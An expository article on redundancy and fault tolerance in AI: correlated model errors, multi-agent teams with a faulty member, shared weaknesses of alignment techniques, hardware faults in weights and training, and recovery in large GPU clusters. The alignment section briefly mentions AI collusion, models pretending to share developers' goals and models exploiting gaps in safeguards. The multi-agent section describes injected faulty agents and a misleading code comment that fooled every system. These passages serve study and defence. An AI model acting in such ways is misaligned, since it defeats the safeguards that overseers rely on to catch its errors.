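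The other objection to N-version programming used to be its cost. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that language models have made programs cheap enough for people to try it again. But the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one leaderboard, against 33 per cent for random choice, and 42 per cent of the time on the other, against 13 per cent. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Using models from several companies therefore protects less than it seems to, and may protect even less as models improve.

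Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a vote. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is approximately

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, n is 2.18. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, when independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent. The best single judge scored 71.8 per cent, and in a second data set the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

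Adding more judges would hardly help. As *k* grows, n approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 for this panel. In an example from *Odds Law* (2026), a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent ones. The correlation can be much higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes.

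Voting among similar models can still be useful. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, three classifiers used the same underlying model but received different inputs. Between 24 and 30 per cent of each classifier's errors were ones the other two did not make, and the majority vote scored 87.7 per cent, higher than any of the three alone.

A panel may also be better at detecting faults than at masking them. Kohli's panel of nine judges was right 90.9 per cent of the time when it was unanimous, but his totals imply that it was right only about 63 per cent of the time when the judges disagreed. A system that halted for human review at every disagreement would catch about nine-tenths of the panel's wrong verdicts, but it would halt on two-thirds of the items. That is worthwhile only if a mistake is much worse than a review.

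### Teams with a faulty member

Agents in a team usually divide up a task instead of voting on it, so a fault in one can spread to all the work that depends on it. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle errors or intercepted its messages and corrupted a fifth of the lines. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts.

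Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, left the agents intact but dropped, delayed, replayed, truncated or altered the messages between them. They tested newer models on 100 tasks, in more than 29,000 runs. Both experiments compared three team structures, and their results seem to conflict on which is best.

| Structure | Performance lost with one faulty agent (Huang and colleagues) | Tasks completed despite a faulty message (Zhou and colleagues) |
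|---|---|---|
| Chain | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| Flat | 10.5% | 53.0% |
| Hierarchical | 5.5% | 3.2% |

Labels such as "hierarchical" cover different designs. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchical teams, a senior agent compared several answers to the same problem. In Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy, a supervisor delegated to a single worker and depended on that worker's report. Their flat team had an extra channel, unaffected by the damage, that carried the worker's evidence straight to the agent making the decision. In both experiments, the most resilient team had a decision-maker with more than one source. The extra channel didn't help when a request was lost before the worker had produced any evidence, and recovery failed when the same fault reached every channel.

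Changing the team's structure also fixed more failures than changing the model. In matched runs, switching to the flat team fixed 19 to 27 per cent of failures, while switching models fixed less than 5 per cent.

Failures caused by damaged messages were harder to notice than those caused by missing messages. Every failure in the fully recorded runs gave an immediate signal when the evidence didn't reach the next agent at all. But when only part of it arrived, 76.2 per cent of the failures were silent, because the message still looked complete enough to use.

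Reviewers can recover much of the performance lost to a faulty agent. In one of Huang and colleagues' programming teams, a faulty agent cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3. Telling every agent to challenge the others' work and adding an inspector to check all messages brought the score back to 75.0. But the reviewers are also language models and can share the weaknesses of the agents they check. All six systems could be misled by a comment in the code claiming that someone had already fixed the bug.

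Evidence of a fault is also useless if no agent acts on it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 per cent of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 per cent of the runs, but no response removed the error.

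### Do alignment techniques share weaknesses?

AI developers also rely on redundancy when they combine several safety techniques in the hope that one will hold if another fails. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten would fail together only once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures were perfectly correlated. Even a shared cause that defeats all ten in just one case in a hundred makes joint failure at least a hundred million times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent.

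Dung and Mai assessed seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The conditions included sudden jumps in capability, collusion between AI systems, and models that learn early in training to pretend to share their developers' goals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer training, was vulnerable to five of the seven. Two related techniques, one using ratings from an AI and the other using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, were vulnerable to the same five and to collusion. Combining these three techniques adds little protection, though they are among the cheapest and easiest to combine.

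Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, shares far fewer weaknesses with representation engineering, which detects and alters concepts inside a model. In Dung and Mai's assessment, the only weakness they clearly share is that a model may generalise from its safety training in dangerous ways. Six of the seven techniques have that weakness. The exception, a proposed system that would answer questions without pursuing goals, would probably be less capable than competing systems.

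These assessments rest on argument rather than measurement, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. They may be too optimistic, because an AI model, unlike a broken sensor, might look for gaps in the other safeguards. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that many alignment methods use helper models to train or check the main one, and that training may reward the main model for exploiting the helpers' mistakes. The paper proposes "fault tolerant alignment", methods that would still work with exploitable helpers, as a direction for research.

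### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers web pages for other companies and blocks attacks on their sites. It has machines in hundreds of cities, so it can easily survive the loss of a few, but in November 2025 one data file disrupted the whole network. Cloudflare (2025) published a post-mortem the same day.

One of Cloudflare's products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model reads a file that lists the traits it considers. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to every machine so that the model could keep up with new bots. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions, and the query began to return duplicate rows. The software had room for 200 traits and normally used about 60. The duplicates pushed the file past this limit, and the code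 that loaded it was not written to handle the error.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic-handling software to a new one, and the two versions responded differently. The new version crashed and returned error pages, even though delivering a page does not require scoring bots. The old version kept delivering pages but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots therefore turned away real visitors, while those who did not use it noticed nothing.

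So the old version's silent fault did less harm than the new version's visible halt. At 13:05 engineers switched two affected services back to the old version, which reduced the disruption.

Finding the cause took much longer than fixing it. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. The team suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down by coincidence. The team stopped producing new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 an older file had restored most traffic. The last services recovered at 17:06. During the outage, many customers could not log in to change their settings, because the login page depended on another Cloudflare product that had also failed.

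A second faulty change on 5 December disrupted 28 per cent of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published two weeks later, identified two places where the company could have contained the November fault. The code that read the file could have fallen back on safe default values, and the main software could have let traffic through when the bot detector crashed.

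The redesign, which Cloudflare completed in spring 2026, adopts both ideas. A service that receives an unreadable file now keeps using the last good one, which the company calls "fail stale". If it has no good copy, it either lets traffic through without the check ("fail open") or blocks it ("fail close"), whichever its engineers judged less harmful. The bot detector fails open. Blocking makes more sense for Access, which checks users' identities before they reach a private application. Access failed during the November outage too, but nobody got in without authentication.

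Cloudflare also releases most configuration changes gradually now and reverses them automatically if problems appear. Identical machines will still fail on the same bad file, but they no longer all receive it at once, so those without it can keep working while engineers repair the rest. Gradual release also slows the response to new bots. Failing open is risky too, because an attacker who crashed the detector when no older file was in place would get through unchecked.

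## Do neural networks tolerate faults in their own weights and calculations?

Cloudflare could redesign its software to deliver pages without the bot detector because the detector is a separate program with one job. A trained neural network has no such divisions. A language model contains billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts together. The same weight may contribute to arithmetic, French grammar and computer code, so engineers can't switch off only the model's French while they repair it.

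The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers. This list passes through dozens of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, units called neurons process it, and the layer adds its results to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every possible next token.

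A "faulty part" can mean several things. A weight may change in memory, and the model then uses the wrong value for every answer until someone reloads the weight. A chip may multiply two numbers wrongly, which affects a single answer when the model is in use but can permanently alter the weights during training. A whole head or layer may also be missing. This rarely happens by accident, but researchers remove heads and layers to find out what they do.

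### Removing heads and layers

Each layer only adds to the list, so the list still reaches the end of the network when one layer contributes nothing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a language model one at a time and found that another layer compensated for the loss. Developers can encourage such tolerance with dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, but the effect appeared even in models trained without it.

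Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced a single attention head's output with its output for unrelated text and measured how far the score of the correct next token fell. If the head had been adding 0.5 to the score and the score fell by only 0.2, the rest of the model had restored 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed this self-repair in several families of models. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that the model sometimes did better without the head. Possibly 30 per cent of it came from a step that rescales the numbers used to compute the final scores. Removing a head tends to make those numbers smaller, and the rescaling then enlarges whatever remains.

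Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose one. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two "core" neurons in each model carried 53 to 57 per cent of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they varied the strength of their signal, λ, from normal (1) through none (0) to fully reversed (−1). They then measured how much 81 later components contributed to the correct verdict. The contribution of each component was roughly

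E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the core neurons and γ is a fixed number. In 68 of the 81 components γ clearly differed from zero, and in 52 of those it was negative. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The component contributes −2 while the core neurons work normally, so it opposes the correct verdict. When their signal disappears, it contributes +1. It seems to have come to the rescue, but it has followed the same formula throughout.

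If Ahmad and colleagues are right, self-repair is not a response to damage, and nothing in the network detects a fault or could report one. Their main evidence comes from a single task with a one-word answer, so their conclusion may not hold for longer text. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method for finding backup heads, which removes the main heads first and then measures which others have become more important. The method's scores correlated positively with the measured repair in 11 of 12 test cases.

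### Weights that a model cannot lose

A network cannot always compensate for the loss of even one weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of the roughly seven billion weights in Llama-7B to zero. The model then wrote gibberish, and its average accuracy on a set of tests fell from 70 to 35 per cent. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 5.67 to 1,211. That is roughly the difference between choosing among six equally likely tokens and choosing among 1,200. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

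This "super weight" helps produce an enormous value that persists through the later layers and lowers the scores of common words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent. Without the weight, its top choice was "the", at 9.0 per cent. Restoring that value by hand recovered only about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

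Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models. In one of them, OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent. Judged by that test alone, the model would seem mediocre, although it could hardly write. Removing weights from five other models had no effect, but those models may still have super weights, because the researchers chose which weights to remove by size alone and a super weight need not be the largest.

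Tolerance also varies widely between models. According to *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025), losing five neurons was enough to ruin one model that handles text and images, while another failed only after losing at least 1,200.

A random fault is very unlikely to hit the one weight in seven billion that matters most. But a flipped bit can turn an ordinary number into a huge one, so random faults are more dangerous than the removal experiments suggest. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), one random bit flip while a model was answering caused abnormal behaviour in 21.7 per cent of cases, and eight flips did so in 85.6 per cent. If the eight flips acted independently, the expected figure would be 1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸, or 85.9 per cent, so earlier flips do not seem to have made the models much more vulnerable to later ones.

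Crashes and other detectable errors rose quickly with the number of bit flips, whereas silently wrong results rose slowly or levelled off. Errors are therefore less likely when there are few flips, but harder to notice. The visible effects range from incoherent text to abrupt failure, and *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) also lists drift in meaning, which a reader could easily miss. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) adds that resilience depends on the task, so a model that passes a test on one task may still be unreliable on another.

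### Silent data corruption in training

Undetected hardware faults cause silent data corruption. These faults usually come from manufacturing defects or ageing chips, and may appear only at certain temperatures or under heavy load. Error-correcting codes protect data in memory, but they can't catch mistakes made during a calculation. Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it was training its Gemini models.

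In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied real faults rather than simulated ones. They borrowed 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests and paired each with a healthy machine. All the healthy machines gave identical results for the same calculation, so any difference within a pair came from a fault. They compared individual calculations, then single training steps, then longer periods of training. In the first two comparisons, they kept overwriting the faulty machine's results with the healthy machine's to stop errors from building up.

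Faults often came in bursts separated by long quiet periods. The worst machine got 2.9 per cent of the values wrong in one type of calculation, while three machines made no errors in that experiment. The largest errors were more than 100 times the correct value. Even so, the errors never changed the gradient, which specifies how training should adjust each weight, by more than 5.1 per cent of its size.

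When the researchers trained models from scratch for a longer period, the loss, a measure of prediction error, was almost the same on faulty and healthy machines, but the weights drifted steadily apart. This need not make a model worse, since many sets of weights can work equally well. When the researchers gave an existing model further training on question-answering tasks, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as those from healthy machines. The answers from these two groups of models differed no more than they would have if the training data had been shuffled.

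One machine was an exception. On one task, its loss jumped near the end of training and the finished model scored zero, compared with 90.8 per cent for the healthy machine's model. Two other machines had similar jumps earlier in training and recovered. The first machine also trained normal models on other tasks, so a normal result on one task was weak evidence that the hardware was sound.

### Errors that fade and errors that last

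Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates the gradient. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits during both. Faults in the backward pass did far more harm because they directly affect the changes to the weights.

Rare faults did little damage. The smallest model reached a loss of 4.30 with a fault in one step out of 1,000, the same as without faults. The loss was 4.33 with a fault in one step out of 100, 4.77 with a fault in one step out of ten, and 7.38 with a fault in every step.

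Training software usually limits the size of the gradient, which prevents most of the damage a fault could do. But if a fault makes the gradient infinite, the limit reduces the whole gradient to zero. The data from that training step are then wasted, and the weights change only through momentum from earlier steps. In a large run, where machines pool their gradients, one faulty chip could waste the step for thousands of others.

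Altenbernd and colleagues' detector looks for sudden changes in R, the typical size of the adjustments in whichever group of weights is changing most. It raises an alarm at step t if

|Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁| > μ / (α√ΔG)

where μ is the average change in R early in training, ΔG is the increase in the gradient's size since the previous step, and α sets the sensitivity. The researchers chose α = 0.05. If the gradient's size rises by 4, R has to change by more than 10 times the average to trigger an alarm, but if it rises by 100, twice the average is enough. After an alarm, the software recomputes the step.

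| Model size | Loss without faults | Loss with faults | Loss with faults and recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million weights | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Detection slowed training by about 1 per cent. Each undetected fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps, while recomputing after an alarm takes roughly one step. Under the halting rule p × L > C, recomputing is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a real fault (p) is more than about 3 per cent. The test conditions favoured recomputing, because the researchers injected especially harmful faults and switched them off during recomputation. A permanent defect might produce the same wrong result twice.

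A fault's immediate effect on training loss can be a poor guide to its lasting harm. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted different parts of the forward pass and compared the largest rise in loss with the rise that remained at the end. In an attention head, queries and keys are numbers that determine how much each earlier token counts, and values are numbers that carry the tokens' information. Corrupted values caused large jumps in loss that faded over later steps. Corrupted queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the most lasting damage. They make the model draw on the wrong tokens without producing any abnormally large number, and training then adjusts the weights based on those tokens.

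This is a problem for detectors that look for large disturbances. When Xia and colleagues tested Altenbernd and colleagues' method on two models, more damage remained after faults that corrupted ten values at a time than after faults that corrupted 100,000, presumably because the larger faults were easier to detect.

TrainSDC therefore calculates all queries and keys twice and compares the results, but it only monitors the rest of the forward pass for unusual growth. In the backward pass, flipping certain bits from 0 to 1 makes a number much larger, while flipping them from 1 to 0 makes it smaller. Small numbers have more zeros in those positions, so TrainSDC multiplies the gradients by 2¹⁵ during the backward pass to make a flip more likely to shrink a number than to enlarge it, then divides them by the same amount afterwards. With 100,000 corrupted values per fault, unprotected training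 broke down, but protected training finished with a loss within 0.001 of the fault-free result. The protection slowed training by 1.65 per cent on one model and 6.76 per cent on the other. Both models had about a billion weights or fewer, and all the faults were simulated and temporary.

### Worse answers from a service that stayed up

Software faults can also degrade a model whose weights are sound. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that affected the company's Claude models in August and September 2025. The service kept running, and most answers were normal.

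The first bug, introduced on 5 August, sent some short requests to servers set up for very long documents. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model until a routine change on 29 August sent more traffic to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than others. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

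An earlier workaround had hidden the remaining bug. In December 2024, engineers noticed that some servers occasionally discarded the most probable next token, and they wrote code to work around it. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper error in the software that picks out the most probable tokens. The error appeared only under certain conditions, and switching on debugging tools could change its behaviour.

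Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic opened its investigation only late in the month. The company's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". On 12 September, more than two weeks after the faulty release, the status-page entry *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 to its list of affected models.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, but a similar case followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced complaints about its coding tool and two related products to three changes. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* dates two deliberate changes to 4 March, when the company reduced the default amount of reasoning to shorten delays, and 16 April, when it told the model to write shorter answers. The second change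 lowered quality by 3 per cent in a later test.

The other change contained a bug. The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity, but from 26 March it went on deleting it at every subsequent turn. The model kept working without the reasons for its earlier choices, and users noticed that it was forgetful and repeated itself. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff had all failed to catch the bug. Anthropic then needed more than a week to confirm the cause. Engineers would probably have found the bug much sooner if it had caused a crash.

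Reversing a software change does little harm compared with leaving millions of users with worse answers. In both years, the lack of a clear alarm delayed the repair.

### Finding the part to repair

A model that compensates for damage may also be closer to failure than its performance suggests. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment on four neurons in each of two small Llama models. Removing one, two or three of them did only mild harm, but removing all four increased perplexity by up to five or six orders of magnitude. A model that had lost three would seem only slightly worse than usual, even though losing the fourth would make it collapse.

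For a finished model, engineers can compare the weights in use with a stored copy and reload any that differ. Repair may be possible even without that copy. In *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post about OLMo-1B, a small patch recovered about 93 per cent of the performance lost by deleting one critical weight, using a different route through the network.

During training, there may be no correct copy of the weights. Developers often train several copies of a model in parallel and can check that their weights match. But as Altenbernd and colleagues point out, a corrupted gradient spreads to every copy when the machines pool their results, so all the copies end up with the same wrong weights. Ma and colleagues tried adding checksums to the calculations, but the checksums did not detect faults reliably. The researchers suggest having a spare set of machines repeat part of the work at each step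 and comparing the gradients.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe how hard it can be to find the machines responsible for numerical faults in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. In a Meta training job on about 32,000 chips, silent corruption and other numerical faults caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to just seven machines. The same machines presumably caused repeated interruptions because restarting the job often put them back to work. Automation dealt with many other hardware failures, but these investigations took from several hours to several days.

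In one case, 32 consecutive weights out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers worked out which machine held those weights and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Meta also built a test that runs the same short training job on many machines, with every source of variation removed, to find any machine whose results differ.

Such tests take machines away from training, and monitoring the machines during training can hide the fault. One faulty machine rarely made errors when Ma and colleagues compared every calculation, but it made errors in every step when they compared results only once per step, probably because the less frequent checks let the chips run under heavier load. The cloud company could run its full tests only when customers were not using a machine, so a machine could deteriorate untested during a run lasting several months. Some of the 15 faulty machines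 had passed their tests before training and failed them afterwards.

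## Should a training run stop whenever a chip fails?

Most faults in a training cluster are easier to notice than silent data corruption. Of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues recorded on about 32,000 chips at Meta, only 37 came from numerical faults. Memory errors, broken connections and crashed software caused many of the others. These faults tend to disable a chip, and training software usually responds by stopping all the healthy chips too.

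### Why one chip stops all the others

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split each copy of it, called a replica, across hundreds or thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs). A large run has several replicas. In synchronous training, each replica processes its own share of the data. The replicas then add up their gradients and all make the same change to their weights, which completes one step. The sum needs a gradient from every replica, and a replica can't calculate its gradient without all its chips, so one missing chip stalls the whole cluster. The software then ends the job, finds a replacement and restarts every chip from the last checkpoint.

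Chips fail often in a large cluster, even though each one rarely fails. *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the mean time between failures of most GPUs at 80,000 hours or more, about nine years. Among 16,000 such GPUs, one would fail every five hours or so, and other parts fail too. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

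Restarting doesn't always work either. In Lablup's cluster, software retried failed jobs automatically, typically every 11 minutes. It made 73 attempts across 12 series of retries, and only four series got the job running again. Recovery by hand succeeded less often, at a rate of 12.5 per cent. A chip that slows down without failing delays every step and may not raise an error. Lablup's operators found such machines only by noticing that some training sessions ran more slowly than others.

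### How often to save

A restart loses all the work since the last checkpoint, so frequent checkpoints make failures cheaper. But saving also takes time. The Young–Daly rule gives the interval between checkpoints that wastes the least time overall:

T = √(2 × S × M)

where S is the time that training pauses for each save and M is the mean time between failures. Young published the rule in 1974, and Daly later refined it to allow for recovery time, according to *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013).

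Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, derive the rule from the time lost per failure:

lost time = S × M/T + T/2 + R

The system saves M/T times between failures, and each save takes time S. A failure happens on average halfway between two checkpoints, so the system has to repeat T/2 of work. The recovery time R doesn't depend on T. Lengthening T reduces the total time spent saving but increases the time spent repeating work, and the sum of the two is smallest when they are equal.

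If a save takes 1 minute and failures come every 18 minutes, T is √36, or 6 minutes. For each failure, the system then spends 3 minutes saving and 3 minutes repeating work. Saving every 3 minutes or every 12 would raise the total from 6 minutes to 7.5, so a rough estimate of M is good enough. In two phases of Lablup's run, however, the actual interval was about three times the optimum, which by this formula makes the total time spent saving and repeating work two-thirds higher than the minimum.

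*A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) warns that the rule is valid only if the time between failures is long compared with the time a save takes, and that it assumes both times stay constant. The rule also treats a failure as equally likely at every moment, but real failures may bunch together. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a machine out of a job.

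If an error is detected late, the newest checkpoint may already contain it. When detection takes longer than the usual interval between checkpoints, Saxena and colleagues find that the best interval is slightly longer than the detection time, and they recommend keeping more than one checkpoint.

Changing the interval also cannot shorten the recovery itself. If each recovery in the example takes 10 minutes, Saxena and colleagues' formula for the highest availability gives an interval of about 8.5 minutes instead of 6, but this raises the share of useful time by less than one percentage point, to about 49 per cent. In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) expect restarts to become the main source of lost time as clusters grow. They project that a cluster of 600,000 GPUs would have a failure every five minutes and might need more than an hour for each restart, so it would hardly ever train.

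### From 32,000 chips to 100,000

Meta's figures show that the share of time lost to stopping can grow quickly as more GPUs are used. On about 32,000 GPUs, restarting from checkpoints left 95 to 97 per cent of the time for effective training. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery of up to 10 minutes, which would leave as little as 44 per cent of the time for training.

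Recovery takes longer partly because the chips have to reconnect to one another. Setting up the connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first step after a restart can also take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step, because the software has to prepare data and compile code.

The 44 per cent depends heavily on the estimate of 18 minutes between failures, and other estimates put failures further apart. Lee and colleagues extrapolate from Llama 3 to one failure every 30 minutes at 96,000 GPUs, which would leave 67 per cent. Meta's rate at 32,000 GPUs was 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. At that rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs, with eight to a server, would be interrupted about every 50 minutes, which would leave 80 per cent.

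However, the calculation leaves out the work that a restarted run has to repeat. Meta commonly saves to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. In *PHOENIX*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate that a restart would repeat 16.7 minutes of work on average, about twice the 8 minutes available. A synchronous run at this scale would have to save much more often to make any progress.

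### Suspending one replica

Meta's remedy is to suspend only the replica that contains the failed chip. Its test used 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each, in four buildings. The procedure has five steps:

1. A chip fails, and its replica doesn't deliver a gradient. The other replicas wait for up to 60 seconds and then treat it as lost.
2. Each surviving replica checks whether all its chips had finished exchanging gradients. If they had, it updates its weights. If not, it discards the gradients and repeats the step.
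3. The survivors reconnect without the lost replica and continue training. The lost replica meanwhile gets a new chip and restarts.
4. When the restarted replica is ready, it compares step numbers with the others. If they are about to train step 100, it copies the weights from the end of step 99 out of a healthy replica's memory while they work.
5. At the end of step 100, the healthy replicas send their gradients and the returning one sends a gradient of zero.

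The zero adds nothing to the sum, but the returning replica still receives the total. It applies this total to the same step-99 weights as the others, so all of them finish step 100 with identical weights. The returning replica doesn't have to redo the work it missed, and the others usually don't have to wait while it copies the weights.

Salpekar and colleagues estimate that losing and regaining a replica stalls the cluster for about 3 minutes instead of 10. Simple arithmetic would give an effective training time of 15/18, or 83 per cent. But the replica still needs 10 minutes to recover, so for 7 of those 15 minutes only 11 of the 12 replicas are training. The correct sum is

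(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The 3-minute total is optimistic. In the single test with 98,000 GPUs, training stalled for about 3 minutes when the replica was lost and for about 100 seconds more when it returned. Meta traced 90 seconds of the first stall to a bug and a safeguard against sudden changes in power demand, and found remedies for both. The 3-minute total seems to depend on those remedies working, but Meta has not repeated the test at that scale. With the measured stalls, effective training time would be about 72 per cent, still far better than 44 per cent.

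Using more, smaller replicas would reduce the loss from each failure, but every replica has to hold the whole model in memory. Meta has settled on 10 to 20 replicas.

When a replica is missing, training steps also use less data, which might harm the model. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 256 GPUs, using models with three billion active weights. Accuracy fluctuated but returned to normal, even when three replicas were absent for 4,000 steps at a time. Making smaller weight changes while replicas were missing smoothed the fluctuations. It is uncertain whether the result holds for a model with trillions of weights, since nobody can afford to train one several times for comparison.

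Lee and colleagues propose masking failures instead. Their design also assigns each group of chips some of the other groups' data, which the group processes when a failure requires it. This keeps any gradient from going missing, but the chips do two to three times as much computation on average. Doubling the computation halves the useful output, so the design makes sense only where restarts would waste even more.

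### Consistency against availability

Meta's replicas still exchange gradients at every step, so a failure briefly stalls them all. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind avoid this by dividing the cluster into "learners", each of which trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others.

A separate program, the syncer, keeps the copies from drifting too far apart. It divides the model into 24 fragments and collects one from the learners at each step, so it collects each fragment once every 24 steps. It merges the versions it receives, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data, and sends the result back. The learners overwrite their own versions with it and continue training.

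The syncer waits for only a minimum number of learners, called the quorum, which was one in most of the experiments. If there is time to spare, it then waits a little longer for others to report. A learner with a broken chip drops out of the merge, and when it has recovered, it copies an up-to-date state from another learner.

Douillard and colleagues describe decoupled training as trading consistency for availability, by analogy with the CAP theorem for distributed databases. Synchronous training is consistent because every chip works from the same weights, but it stops when any chip is missing. Decoupled learners keep training when chips fail, but their weights differ slightly.

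The researchers simulated much larger clusters than anyone has built, assuming that each chip fails once a year on average. With 2.4 million chips, one fails about every 13 seconds. They compared the learners with ordinary training and with "elastic" training, which pauses to reconfigure and then continues without the group of chips around the failed one. The table shows the share of the cluster's time spent on useful work.

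| | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synchronous run, no elasticity | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| One synchronous run, elastic | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| Eight learners | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| Sixteen learners | 99% | 96% | 86% |

With eight learners, each has 300,000 of the 2.4 million chips, and a single elastic run on 300,000 chips also scores 80 per cent. Dividing the cluster therefore makes each part about as reliable as a smaller cluster. The gain is modest at 150,000 chips, where elasticity alone does fairly well.

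Douillard and colleagues trained models with five billion weights while simulating the failures of 1.2 million chips, and model quality hardly suffered. Models trained with eight learners averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for elastic training.

But too little consistency does harm a model. In a test with chips of different speeds, waiting for all eight learners gave an average score of 37.6 on image tests but left chips idle for 16 per cent of the time. Waiting for only one learner eliminated the idle time but lowered the score to 25.7. Adding the short extra wait raised the score to 37.0 with no idle time. The largest models in these experiments had nine billion weights, and larger ones might be more sensitive to inconsistency.

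### Restarting on the same chip

Sometimes the training program crashes but the chip still works. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026) point out in *Leto* that ordinary recovery doesn't take advantage of this. The program loses its memory when it crashes, so the system reloads an old checkpoint and repeats the work done since that checkpoint was saved.

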